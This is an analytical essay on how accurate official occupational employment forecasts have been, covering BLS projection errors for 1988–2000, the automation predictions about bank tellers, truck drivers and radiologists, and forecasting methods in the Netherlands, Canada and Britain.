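The analysts also expected computers to create work for the people who ran and repaired them. Repair work grew slowly because the machines broke down less often and many could diagnose their own faults. The number of computer operators fell. Alpert and Auyer don't explain why, but a likely reason is that office staff could run smaller computers themselves.

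Clerical (administrative support) jobs as a whole grew by 15.8 percent, more than the projected 11.9 percent. BLS overestimated employment of secretaries, stenographers and typists by more than a million jobs, but underestimated employment of adjusters, investigators and collectors by about 400,000. The number of bill collectors more than doubled.

In factories, warehouses and shops, BLS mostly made the opposite mistake. It projected that the number of operators, fabricators and labourers, then 16.7 million, would grow by 1.1 percent, but it grew by 13.6 percent. It expected the number of hand packers to fall by 75,000, but it rose by 384,000. Cashiers gained almost a million jobs, more than any other occupation, even though shops installed the scanners that BLS had expected. Half of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to lose the most jobs grew.

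Alpert and Auyer conclude that BLS overestimated automation in these jobs. They inferred this from employment, without data on how many machines firms had bought, so they could not tell whether firms bought the machines late or the machines saved less labour than expected.

BLS did better with some occupations in which people worked closely with computers. It projected 53 percent growth for systems analysts, who grew by 62 percent, and its projection for bank tellers was within two percentage points of the actual change.

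### Industry totals or staffing patterns

To find the source of the errors, Alpert and Auyer repeated the two recalculations that BLS had done for 1984–95. One used the actual industry totals, so any remaining error came from the projected staffing patterns, and the other used the actual staffing patterns, which left only the error from the projected industry totals.

| Occupation | Absolute percent error | Error with actual industry totals | Error with actual staffing patterns |
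|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records technicians | 21.3 | 25.7 | 1.7 |
| Sewing machine operators, garment | 79.2 | 14.3 | 56.6 |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 15.6 | 30.8 | 10.5 |
| Word processors and typists | 91.7 | 129.2 | 12.4 |
| Travel agents | 64.2 | 66.6 | 0.4 |
| Hand packers and packagers | 45.1 | 41.8 | 8.8 |
| Mean of all 338 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 9.3 |

The United States had 47,000 medical records technicians in 1988. BLS projected 75,000 for 2000, but there were 95,000, an error of 21.3 percent. Replacing the projected staffing patterns with the actual ones cuts the error to 1.7 percent, so BLS had underestimated how many technicians each employer would want. It had expected health care employers to save money by moving tasks to less skilled staff, but they did so more than it expected. Replacing the projected industry totals with the actual ones increases the error,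 because BLS had slightly overestimated employment in the industries where these technicians worked, which offset part of the staffing error.

For garment sewing machine operators, by contrast, most of the error came from the industry projection. BLS projected that their number would fall from 620,000 to 531,000, but it fell to 297,000. With the actual industry totals, the projection would have been about 340,000, only 14.3 percent too high. With the actual staffing patterns instead, it would still have been 56.6 percent too high. BLS had expected clothing industry employment to shrink by 1.5 percent a year, but it shrank by 6 percent. The analysts had identified overseas production, cheap imports and labour-saving machinery as the causes, but underestimated their effect.

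As with medical records technicians, staffing patterns were the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations. Industry totals were the main source for 21 percent, and the two contributed equally to the rest. Even a model of the economy that projected industry employment perfectly would have reduced the mean error only from 23.2 to 22.6 percent, while perfect knowledge of staffing patterns would have reduced it to 9.3 percent.

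Technology is only one reason staffing patterns change. Alpert and Auyer also cite outsourcing and the growth of temporary-help agencies, and some of the error comes from changes in the occupation codes. BLS projected that the number of electrical and electronics engineers would grow by 40 percent, but it fell by 16 percent. However, in 1989 BLS began counting computer engineers separately, which moved workers out of the older occupation.

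The calculation also shows that BLS misjudged office technology by more than the headline errors suggest. The industries that employed secretaries grew faster than BLS expected. With the correct industry growth, its staffing patterns would have produced a projection of about 3.7 million secretaries instead of 3.3 million, doubling the error. The same correction raises the projection for typists to about 1.1 million, above the 985,000 who worked in 1988. BLS expected typists' share of jobs to decline so little that, with the correct industry growth, it would have projected a rise in their number instead of a fall.

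BLS projected that travel agents would be the 12th fastest-growing occupation because it expected business travel and disposable income to rise. Both did, but travel agents ranked 260th of the 338 occupations in actual growth. Alpert and Auyer attribute this to online booking, which BLS did not anticipate in 1988. Their own calculation supports this explanation only in part. When actual staffing patterns replace the projected ones, the error almost disappears, so BLS was about right about the size of the industries where travel agents worked. If customers had abandoned agencies for the web, the agencies should have shrunk too. Instead, travel agents' share of the jobs in those industries fell, and the data on those shares date from 1998, when online booking was still new. The internet probably explains less of this miss than Alpert and Auyer suggest. It is a better explanation for the much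 steeper fall in travel agents between 1996 and 2006.

### Measuring conservatism

The 1990–91 *Occupational Outlook Handbook* gave each occupation one of six growth descriptions, each standing for a fixed range of percentage change. Alpert and Auyer compared the projected distribution with the actual one.

| Description | Change, 1988–2000 | Occupations projected | Occupations actual |
|---|---|---|---|
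| Much faster than average | +31% or more | 11.2% | 31.4% |
| Faster than average | +20% to +30% | 19.5% | 10.1% |
| About as fast as average | +11% to +19% | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| More slowly than average | +4% to +10% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| Little or no change | −3% to +3% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Decline | −4% or more | 15.1% | 25.7% |

BLS placed 30 percent of occupations in the average band, but only 14.8 percent ended up there. It placed 26 percent in the top and bottom bands combined, and 57 percent ended up there. BLS projected average growth of 55 percent for the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest, while the 20 that did grow fastest averaged 110 percent.

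Faster economic growth accounts for some of this. BLS set the bands when it expected total employment to grow by 15.3 percent. Employment grew by 21.7 percent, so an occupation that merely kept pace with the economy landed in the "faster than average" band. But growth cannot explain why 87 occupations ended up in the bottom band when BLS had put 51 there, since faster growth should have meant fewer declines.

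Of the 338 occupations, 106 lost jobs, counting small losses, and BLS had projected a decline for only 32 of those. It was right about the direction of change for roughly 70 percent of all the occupations. Predicting growth for every occupation would have been right for 69 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) gives the same results in terms of the growth descriptions that *Handbook* readers saw. BLS chose the right description for 87 occupations and a neighbouring one for another 100. For 12 occupations, it projected much faster than average growth and employment declined, or the reverse, which was the largest error possible on the scale. The middle description was of little use to readers even for very large occupations, where BLS usually does best. BLS gave it to six of them, and two grew at that rate, according to BLS's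 *When the future becomes the past*.

Part of the conservatism came from the way analysts turned their judgements into numbers. Under the guidelines for this round, a "small" change in an occupation's share of an industry's jobs meant 5 to 9 percent, a "moderate" change 10 to 19 percent, and a "significant" one 20 percent or more. The BLS projection implied that typists' share of all jobs would fall by 19 percent, but it fell by 60 percent. In the early 1990s BLS extended the scale, so that a "large" change meant 20 to 35 percent and a "very large" one 50 percent or more. This may have helped, but BLS again greatly underestimated the fall in typists for 1996–2006.

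Bishop and Carter (1990) warned in *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate* that the 2000 projections would be too cautious. Their own forecast, from a regression on each occupational group's share of employment between 1972 and 1989, gave professional, technical and managerial jobs 71 percent of all job growth to 2000. The BLS projected 44 percent, and the actual share in Alpert and Auyer's data was 38 percent.

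The comparison is not quite fair to Bishop and Carter, though it appears to clearly favor the BLS analysts. Bishop and Carter worked mainly with the household survey, which had shown much faster growth in managerial jobs during the 1980s than BLS's workplace data. Scoring their forecast properly would require the household figures for 2000, which neither evaluation of this round includes.

### The test against naive benchmarks

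Stekler and Thomas report a mean error of 45.2 percent for the 338 occupations, almost twice Alpert and Auyer's 23.2 percent. They cite the earlier article but do not explain the difference. The errors that Alpert and Auyer published, by occupation and in bands, rule out the higher figure. Even if every occupation with an error under 60 percent had the largest error its band allows, the mean would be about 28 percent.

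The two teams also disagree about the employment-weighted mean, and Stekler and Thomas are more likely to be right on this figure. Alpert and Auyer give 4.43 percent, but their own bands imply at least 10 percent, which is consistent with Stekler and Thomas's 15.0 percent. The most credible figures for this round are therefore 23.2 percent unweighted and 15.0 percent weighted.

For the hundreds of detailed occupations, Stekler and Thomas could use only the static model as a benchmark, because changes in some definitions since 1976 prevented them from extending past trends. BLS's dissimilarity index was 7.64 percent and the benchmark's was 8.43 percent, so BLS's error was about 9 percent smaller. In the rounds since 2004, BLS's error has been 4 to 13 percent smaller than the benchmark's.

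BLS did much better on the nine major groups, for which a trend was available. Its index was 2.12 percent, compared with 3.12 percent for unchanged shares and 4.53 percent for a continuation of the 1976–88 trend. Extending the trend had beaten BLS in Bishop and Carter's test of the 1980s, but here it did worse than assuming no change.

The number of managers grew by 66 percent between 1976 and 1988. BLS projected that growth would slow to 22 percent from 1988 to 2000, and the actual figure was 21.9 percent, making this the most accurate projection for any of the nine groups. The 66 percent comes from the household survey, however, so some of the apparent slowdown may reflect a change of source.

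The results for industries were closer. BLS identified 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, and the trend rule identified 13. Across 174 industries, BLS had the lower dissimilarity index, at 6.89 percent against 8.09 percent for the trend rule.

BLS was less successful at picking out fast-growing occupations. Only six of the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did, and four of those six were in health care, though 15 of its 20 choices finished in the top quarter. The rank correlation between projected and actual growth across all 338 occupations was 0.43, compared with 0.64 for industries.

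That correlation comes mostly from the occupations with the highest and lowest projected growth. Stekler and Thomas divided the occupations into five equal groups by projected growth and again by actual growth. Of the 67 that BLS expected to grow fastest, 32 finished in the fastest group, and of the 67 it expected to do worst, 30 finished in the slowest. About 13 would be expected in each case by chance. Of the 68 in the middle group, 15 finished in the middle, which is about what chance would produce.

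## Bank tellers, truck drivers and radiologists

At different times, forecasters have expected machines to replace most bank tellers, truck drivers and radiologists. BLS projected employment of tellers and truck drivers both before and after those predictions, so the predictions and the BLS projections can both be compared with later counts. BLS has listed radiologists separately only in recent rounds, and earlier data on them come from the American Medical Association.

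### Bank tellers

*Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997) reports that Americans made fewer than 10 million cash machine transactions in 1975 and 10 billion in 1995. Bank employment grew through the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, peaked at 1.5 million in 1989, and had fallen by more than 6 percent by 1996.

Some in the industry expected much larger cuts. In 1991, a study by Andersen Consulting and the Bank Administration Institute projected 20 percent fewer branches and employees by 2000, according to American Banker's *50% Fewer Branches?*. Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that some analysts predicted another 20 percent cut in bank jobs by the end of the following decade.

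BLS at first projected slight growth for tellers, and later a decline.

| Round | Tellers at start | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 522,000 | 546,000 (+4.6%) | 555,000 (+6.2%) |
| 1996–2006 | 545,000 | 550,000 (+0.8%) | 608,000 (+11.4%) |
| 1998–2008 | | loss of 31,000 | no BLS evaluation |
| 2000–10 | | loss of 59,000 | no BLS evaluation |

The BLS projection of teller employment in 2000 was within 1.6 percent of the actual figure, but only because two large errors cancelled out. Alpert and Auyer calculated that the error would have been 18.3 percent if BLS had known the size of each industry, and 15.2 percent if it had known the staffing patterns. Their table omits the direction of these errors, but banks cut jobs in the early 1990s while the number of tellers grew over the whole period, so BLS probably overestimated bank employment and underestimated the tellers'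 share of it. If so, BLS would have projected about 453,000 tellers had it known the size of the banks, a fall of 13 percent, presumably because it expected cash machines to replace more tellers than they did.

BLS made a different mistake for 1996–2006. It missed the growth in tellers because it expected banks and other depository institutions to shrink. According to Wyatt, it projected that they would lose 74,000 jobs, but they gained 265,000. These institutions had 27.0 tellers per 100 jobs in 1996 and 26.6 in 2006, while BLS's projections implied 28.2 for 2006. With that ratio and the actual job growth, BLS would have projected about 645,000 tellers, 6 percent too many.

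BLS projected teller losses in its next two rounds, in *Occupations losing the largest number of jobs, projected 1998-2008* and *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*. There were 608,000 tellers in 2006, compared with 555,000 in 2000, although new occupation codes make the comparison rough. Teller employment was therefore probably still rising more than halfway through both decades. It began to fall around 2010, about a decade later than BLS expected.

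James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, explained why cash machines did not eliminate teller jobs. The machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to operate, so banks opened more of them to attract customers. If machines cut the number of tellers per branch by a third, banks must open 50 percent more branches to employ the same number of tellers. Tellers also spent less time handing out cash and more time helping customers with other needs.

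Changes in bank regulation are another possible explanation for the extra branches. In 1980 Congress began to remove the limits on the interest that banks could pay depositors. *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi 1996) reports that banks then competed harder for customers and looked for ways to cut costs. In 1994 Congress also let banks open branches across state lines. Banks might have opened many new branches even without cash machines. National totals cannot separate the two causes because both changes happened over the same years. A better test would compare states that relaxed their branching rules at different times.

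Contemporaries had expected deregulation to have the opposite effect. American Banker's *Farewell to 250,000 Bank Jobs* described a forecast of job losses based partly on the view that restricted competition had left the country with too many bank offices. Morisi wrote that failures and mergers had reduced bank employment and that cash machines might have too. Craig found that an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2 percent after allowing for differences in size, lending and prices, so he attributed the decline to technology. Bank employment soon began to rise again.

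Mobile banking is the usual explanation for the fall in teller numbers since about 2010. Cash machines make a branch cheaper to run, but customers who can pay bills and deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit one. Bessen's mechanism works only while customers want branches, which would explain why teller numbers held up after cash machines arrived but fell as mobile banking spread. The financial crisis of 2007–09 also pushed banks to cut costs, so phones may not account for the whole decline.

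### Truck drivers

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each one needs. Heavy truck drivers and bank tellers were in the high-risk group, with a probability of automation above 70 percent, while physicians were close to zero.

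These probabilities are hard to score as forecasts because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs employers would cut or by when. Many readers still took their 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses, and it encouraged predictions that driverless trucks would soon put millions of drivers out of work.

| Round | Drivers covered | At start | Projected | Actual |
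|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | Light and heavy trucks | 2,399,000 | 2,768,000 (+15.4%) | 3,072,000 (+28.0%) |
| 2008–18 | Heavy trucks | 1,798,000 | 2,031,000 (+12.9%) | 1,959,000 (+8.9%) |
| 2019–29 | Heavy trucks | 2,030,000 | 2,061,000 (+1.5%) | |

BLS underestimated growth in driver employment in the first of these rounds mainly because it underestimated total employment in the industries that used drivers. Alpert and Auyer calculated that correct industry totals would have cut its error from 9.9 to 3.4 percent.

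In its 2008–18 projections, BLS overestimated the number of heavy truck drivers in 2018 by 72,000, mostly because it overestimated total employment. It expected drivers to hold 1.222 percent of all jobs, and they held 1.217 percent. With the correct total, the projected share would have given 1,967,000 drivers, only 8,000 too many. The projected share was very accurate, but this doesn't show how well BLS could forecast the effect of driverless trucks, because companies were not yet using them commercially in 2018.

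The 2019–29 round will be a better test. BLS projected that employment of heavy truck drivers would grow more slowly than total employment, leaving about 45,000 fewer drivers in 2029 than if the occupation kept its share of jobs. If the occupation were instead to lose 44 percent of its jobs over two decades, a quarter of them, or about 500,000, would be gone by 2029. In 2025, with four years of the round left, the US company Aurora began hauling freight commercially in Texas with driverless trucks.

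Some predictions also overstated how many drivers driverless trucks could replace, because they were based on a category of about 3 million jobs that includes delivery drivers who also sell goods. About 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of them, such as cement truck drivers, do not work the long motorway routes that suit driverless trucks best.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning, which uses these networks, to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A paper in a leading radiology journal similarly warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". In 2013, Frey and Osborne had rated physicians among the occupations least likely to be automated.

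The American Medical Association counts doctors whose main activity is patient care.

| Year | Radiologists | Share of physicians in patient care |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28,444 | 4.39% |
| 2010 | 34,230 | 4.55% |
| 2016 | 36,493 | 4.35% |
| 2019 | 37,068 | 4.26% |

The number of radiologists rose by 1.6 percent in the three years after Hinton's 2016 prediction. Their share of physicians fell, and there would have been about 2,500 more radiologists in 2019 if it had stayed at its 2010 level. But most of that fall came before 2016. Insurers' payments for scans, the ageing of the population and retirements also affect the number of radiologists.

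BLS counted 28,200 radiologists in 2024 and projects 29,000 in 2034, an increase of 2.7 percent. The 2024 figure is not evidence of a decline since 2019, because BLS and the American Medical Association count doctors differently. BLS expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, but it expects strong demand for health care to more than offset the effect on employment. The projected growth is well below the 7.2 percent for health care practitioners and technical workers as a group, and BLS does not say how much of the difference is due to AI.

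Another set of projections, made for the Association of American Medical Colleges, includes a fall in demand for radiologists between 2019 and 2034. The forecasters used demographic trends and current treatment rates and left out technology, so the projected fall does not support Hinton's prediction.

Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the jobs. Many studies have found that AI interprets particular kinds of medical image at least as well as radiologists do, and US regulators have authorised more AI devices for radiology than for any other specialty. But radiologists do many things besides reading images, and hospitals kept ordering more scans. Eight years into the ten that Hinton allowed, which ended in 2026, BLS found no collapse in the occupation.

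### Handel's study of occupations at risk

In 2022, BLS published a wider test by Michael Handel in its *Monthly Labor Review*. Handel collected the occupations that widely cited books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. He compared what happened to 27 of them with BLS projections, and discussed radiologists separately.

He put ten of the 27 occupations in a group that earlier computers had probably affected little, so that any job losses would be due to AI and robots. The ten include truck drivers, janitors, fast food workers, translators and surgeons. Office software, the internet or other older technologies had already affected the other 17, which include cashiers, journalists and telemarketers.

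| Group or occupation | Actual, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 | Projected, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten affected mainly by AI and robots | +10.4% | +8.7% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| Seventeen affected by older computing | +7.1% | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| All US jobs | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% | +3.7% |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% | +4.2% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35.1% | +13.7% | +29.7% | +11.4% |
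| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% | +20.0% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% | −11.2% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% | −2.9% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% | −14.2% |

The figures for 1999–2009 come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed, so they are only a rough guide to the earlier trend.

The ten occupations thought to be most exposed to new technology grew about twice as fast as the economy between 2008 and 2018. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers predicted that fast food employment would fall by a quarter to a half by about 2030. Fast food employment grew by almost 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Shops had sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent between 2008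 and 2018.

Handel also checked how often occupations shrink fast enough to lose 47 percent of their jobs in two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of jobs, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Most of the largest losses came from older technologies or from offshoring. The number of telephone operators fell by 90 percent and the number of typists by 80 percent. Total employment in the 669 occupations he followed still grew by 17 percent.

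These findings are strong evidence against the claim that AI and robots were already destroying jobs on a large scale in the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's longer forecast period, because only about five years of the data come after their paper. Handel's results for individual occupations also show that he is too confident in the BLS projections.

Total employment in the 27 occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 percent BLS projected. Handel concluded that these results gave no reason to think BLS would systematically underestimate job losses up to 2029. But the total was accurate because BLS projected about 690,000 too few jobs in the group of ten, which largely offset the roughly 790,000 too many it projected in the group of seventeen. Much of the excess came from overestimating growth in the whole economy, since BLS was nearly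 right about that group's share of jobs.

The projections for occupations that shrank are more worrying. Twelve of the 26 occupations with comparable figures lost jobs, but BLS had projected a decline for only four of them. Three of those four, telemarketers, journalists and computer programmers, each shrank by more than four times the projected percentage. The weaker economy cannot explain gaps that large. BLS then projected much smaller declines than these for all three in 2019–29, and Handel acknowledges that it may have been too optimistic about each of them. But BLS does not always underestimate declines. Of the three other occupations on Handel's list with projected losses, welders lost fewer jobs than projected, and farmworkers and freight movers gained jobs. Alpert and Auyer's figures show that in the 1988–2000 round BLS projected small losses for data entry keyers and industrial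 truck operators, and both occupations grew.

AI did not cause most of these declines. BLS analysts attribute the loss of telemarketing jobs mainly to caller ID and do-not-call registries, and much of the loss of programming jobs to offshoring. But a forecaster who underestimates declines from other causes may well underestimate those caused by AI.

### Is the past pace a guide?

BLS assumes a steady pace of technological change in its 2024–34 projections, arguing that such change has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expect. Handel gives several reasons. An occupation covers many different jobs and a job covers many tasks, so a machine that does one task rarely replaces the worker. Employers often give workers new tasks, or reduce staff through retirement instead of layoffs. Lower costs and a growing population also increase demand for whatever the occupation produces.

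All of this happened with tellers and radiologists, so slow change is a reasonable starting assumption. But apart from slow retirement, Handel's reasons may not hold for a more capable technology. Employers move workers to new tasks only if people do those tasks better or more cheaply than machines, and greater demand creates jobs only if the extra output still needs workers. Past technologies mostly automated a few tasks and left the rest to people. If AI can do most of an occupation's tasks, including the new ones that appear as the work changes, the historical record may be a poor guide.

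A long stable period can mislead forecasters, as the history of bank tellers shows. The number of tellers was still rising in 2006, after three decades of cash machines, but it began to fall a few years later. An analyst who extended the trend in 2006 would have judged the occupation safe, although the trend showed only that it could survive cash machines.

Handel cites the gradual changes in the BLS projections up to 2029 as support for the view that automation will be slow. But BLS assumed a gradual pace when it made those projections, so their agreement with the past adds no independent evidence about the future.

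Radiology is the best answer to this objection, because AI became very good at a central task and employment still did not fall. This shows that a job can survive when a machine can do one of its main tasks, but not what would happen if AI could do the rest of a radiologist's work or if hospitals stopped needing more scans. To see a change coming, forecasters would need to track output per worker, such as scans per radiologist or freight per driver, as well as headcount. If scans per radiologist and the number of scans both doubled, employment would not change, but it would start to fall once scans per radiologist grew faster than the number of scans.

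## Official forecasts in the Netherlands, Canada and Britain

The Dutch, Canadian and British governments also pay for forecasts of employment by occupation. Their forecasters start from the same basic method as BLS, but some use a shorter horizon or broader occupational groups, and some forecast labour shortages as well as jobs. They have published fewer comparisons of their forecasts with actual outcomes than BLS has, and most of the usable evidence on accuracy is Dutch.

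### Planning forecasts and fixed ratios

BLS developed the method in the 1950s. Hughes writes in a study of occupational forecasting that planners then argued forecasts could guide education planning, and so match workers to jobs more smoothly than markets would alone. Ignaczak's *Projecting Labour Market Needs in Canada* describes the usual steps. A government set out the industries it expected or wanted, calculated how many workers of each kind those industries would need, and set targets for schools and colleges to supply them. In 1965 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on one such experiment in six countries.

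The weak point was the ratio of workers to output, which planners often held fixed. Suppose a country plans to double its steel output in ten years, and its steel industry has 10,000 workers, including 300 engineers. With fixed ratios, planners would forecast a need for 20,000 workers, including 600 engineers. If output per worker instead grows by 4 percent a year, the industry will need only about 13,500 workers, including 405 engineers, so the forecast for engineers is 48 percent too high. If new equipment also raises engineers' share of the workforce from 3 to 5 percent, the industry will need about 675 engineers, and the forecast is 11 percent too low. Planners who ignored both changes could therefore train too many or too few engineers, without knowing in advance which.

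*The practice of manpower forecasting* (Ahamad and Blaug, 1973) collected case studies of such forecasts at the London School of Economics. *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient Manpower Requirements Model, 1960-1970* (Freeman, 1980) tested the assumption of fixed ratios and found that it performed better than the steel example suggests. Shifts between industries explained much of the change in employment across detailed occupations, though with wide margins of error. Employers did respond to wages, which the method ignores, but the method worked in the 1960s because relative wages moved only moderately compared with the mix of industries. Between 1988 and 2000, by contrast, changes in staffing within industries caused most of the error in the BLS projections.

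Most forecasters have since dropped targets for education, Ignaczak writes, because the targets generally proved inaccurate. They kept the chain from industries to occupations.

### The Netherlands

The Research Centre for Education and the Labour Market (ROA) at Maastricht University makes the Dutch forecasts. According to Dupuy's *An evaluation of labour market forecasts by type of education and occupation*, the first appeared in 1989, after a pilot in 1987. The education ministry wanted them chiefly to help pupils and students choose courses. They still cover six years because that is about the time between choosing a course and starting work.

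Bakens, Dijksman and colleagues (2025), in *De arbeidsmarkt naar opleiding en beroep tot 2030*, forecast the labour market for 114 occupational groups and 102 types of education. They start with growth forecasts from the government's economic bureau, which another research group divides among 21 industries. They then estimate how each industry's mix of occupations is shifting, using data since 1996 and the industry's expected output and investment. Technology affects the forecasts through these shifts, so a new technology is captured mainly to the extent that it resembles earlier ones or arrives with new investment. Bakens and colleagues list robots and AI among the sources of uncertainty, and say they draw on ROA's other research on the subject.

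ROA also estimates how many openings will arise when people retire, fall ill or leave an occupation. It expects 2.3 million openings between 2025 and 2030, 91 percent of them to replace people who leave. ROA counts a departure as an opening only if the employer needs a new worker, so a technology that let firms leave posts empty would reduce replacement openings as well as those from growth.

For each type of education, ROA divides the expected supply of workers by the expected demand and turns the ratio into a rating.

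| Supply ÷ demand | Rating of graduates' prospects |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or less | Very good |
| Above 0.85, up to 1.00 | Good |
| Above 1.00, up to 1.05 | Reasonable |
| Above 1.05, up to 1.15 | Moderate |
| Above 1.15 | Poor |

These bands are narrow compared with usual forecasting errors. With 95 job seekers for 100 openings, prospects are good. If demand turns out 10 percent lower, the ratio rises to 1.06 and prospects are moderate, two ratings down. ROA rates occupations on a similar five-step scale, by how hard it will be for employers to recruit staff with the education they want. In 2025 it discovered that it had calculated this index from a longer run of data instead of from 2024 alone, as intended. The correction greatly changed the rating of 11 occupational groups.

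ROA has evaluated its own work since at least 1994, when Borghans, van Eijs and de Grip (1994), in *An evaluation of labour market forecasts by type of education and occupation*, scored its forecasts for 1992. Wilson (2011), in *Evaluating Projections of Changing Skill Needs*, compared the Dutch evaluations with those from other countries. The comparison uses two measures. The loss is the squared error, after dividing the error by employment in the category:

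loss = ((actual − forecast) ÷ employment)²

The score is the average loss of the forecast divided by the average loss of a naive benchmark, which Wilson calls "same as before". A score below 1 means the forecast beat the benchmark.

Wilson judged the Dutch forecasts broadly right in qualitative terms and found that their scores had generally improved over time. But many scores were above 1, especially for replacement, so assuming no change would have been more accurate in those cases. ROA's losses were still smaller for replacement than for growth. Departures from an occupation probably change little from one period to the next, which makes them easy to forecast but makes the no-change benchmark hard to beat. Suppose 30 percent of an occupation's workers need replacing over the period, ROA forecasts 27 percent, and the previous rate was 28 percent. ROA's error is only 3 percentage points,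 but the benchmark's is 2, so ROA's score is 0.0009 ÷ 0.0004, or 2.25.

ROA's latest evaluation is *Evaluatie van arbeidsmarktprognoses naar beroep* (Bakens, Fouarge and de Lombaerde, 2021). According to the summary in ROA (2021), it compared the recruitment ratings ROA had forecast in 2013 with ratings based on what later happened in each occupation.

| Result | Occupational groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
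| Correct rating | 37 | 33% |
| One rating away | 51 | 46% |
| Two or more ratings away | 24 | 21% |

If forecasts and outcomes were spread evenly over the five ratings, guessing would give the correct rating 20 percent of the time and come within one step 52 percent of the time. ROA did better, coming within one step 79 percent of the time. But outcomes are unlikely to be spread evenly, and the summary includes no tougher benchmark, such as repeating each occupation's previous rating. The largest errors were mostly in small occupations, as in the US record.

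The test is weaker still because nobody can observe the "actual" rating. The evaluators estimated it from outcomes such as wages, hours and contracts, and ROA's chart labels the result "fitted". If they fitted it to the forecasts themselves, some of the agreement was guaranteed by the method. They also found that occupations with more forecast openings had more vacancies, but large occupations have more of both, so some of this relationship would appear even if ROA knew only each occupation's size. The ratings were less closely linked to later changes in the labour market, though wages and hours did tend to rise where ROA had forecast shortages.

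Bakens and colleagues call the Dutch forecasts comparable in quality to the BLS projections, citing the BLS scorecard for 2012–22. In that scorecard, BLS scores shares of employment over ten years. ROA's evaluators tested ratings and vacancies over a shorter period, so the results cannot show which forecaster did better.

ROA also updates the Dutch forecasts unusually often, once a year. In 2019 it expected construction employment to grow by 1.9 percent a year until 2024, but in 2021 it expected a fall of 0.4 percent a year until 2026. It blamed weaker economic growth and Dutch limits on nitrogen emissions, which restricted large building projects. Forecasts of shortages can be steadier. ROA (2026) raised its growth forecast, but the shortages it expected hardly changed, because about 90 percent of demand still came from replacing workers who leave.

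Publishing a forecast may also change the outcome. ROA researchers told a randomly chosen group of Dutch secondary school pupils about actual job prospects and wages in occupations they liked, and those pupils more often chose vocational courses with better prospects. If enough students respond this way, a forecast of shortages will look wrong because it helped prevent them. Wilson makes the same point about forecasts in general. Fouarge, who directs ROA, therefore objects in *Hoe interpreteer je de ROA-prognoses eigenlijk?* (2025) when politicians treat the forecasts as a reason to cap places on courses. Fouarge argues that employers facing a shortage raise pay, offer more hours or hire people with related training, so demand minus supply does not measure a real gap.

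### Canada

The Canadian Occupational Projection System (COPS) dates from 1982 and replaced a smaller programme that left out most occupations requiring education beyond secondary school. At first it kept staffing ratios fixed. Ignaczak reports that users soon became dissatisfied with the accuracy of the forecasts. In 1991 the forecasters let the ratios vary and gave analysts' judgement a more formal role.

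Canada's employment ministry, ESDC, now forecasts ten years ahead for 516 occupations, according to its *Canadian Occupational Projection System (COPS)*. In the version Ignaczak described around 2011, analysts forecast each occupation's share of an industry's jobs from a time trend and how far the economy was below or above its normal capacity. The time trend usually mattered more. Analysts then reviewed and adjusted the results. A technology too recent to have affected the trend would therefore change the forecast only if an analyst adjusted for it. The Brookfield Institute's *Ahead by a Decade* criticised COPS for relying largely on past trends and gave its own forecast to 2030, allowing for disruptive technology, scarce resources and an ageing population.

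Like ROA, the Canadian forecasters compare job openings with job seekers. They call an occupation balanced unless its gap is more than two standard deviations from the average for the whole economy. In the forecast for 2011–20, they rated 21 of the 25 broad occupational groups balanced. With a band that wide, a forecaster could match most of the ratings by calling every group balanced, so even a high score for accuracy would be little evidence of skill.

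Ignaczak, who worked at the ministry, gave no accuracy scores and called evaluation "tricky and costly". COPS is hard to evaluate partly because it combines expected hiring with the jobs that graduates would ideally take, and nobody can later observe the gap between the two. Ignaczak also doubted that numerical forecasts suited policy work, because they might give users a false sense of certainty. ESDC publishes the forecasts with a notice that it does not guarantee their accuracy.

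### Britain and the European Union

The University of Warwick's Institute for Employment Research and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics produced a series of ten-year British employment forecasts. The seventh, *Working Futures 2017-2027*, came out just before the pandemic. It covered 75 industries and 369 occupations and projected nearly a million more jobs, according to Education and Employers, a British charity. The forecasters divide each occupation's expected change into growth of the whole economy, growth of its industries, and changes in staffing within those industries. As in the BLS projections, technology affects the forecasts mainly through the staffing changes.

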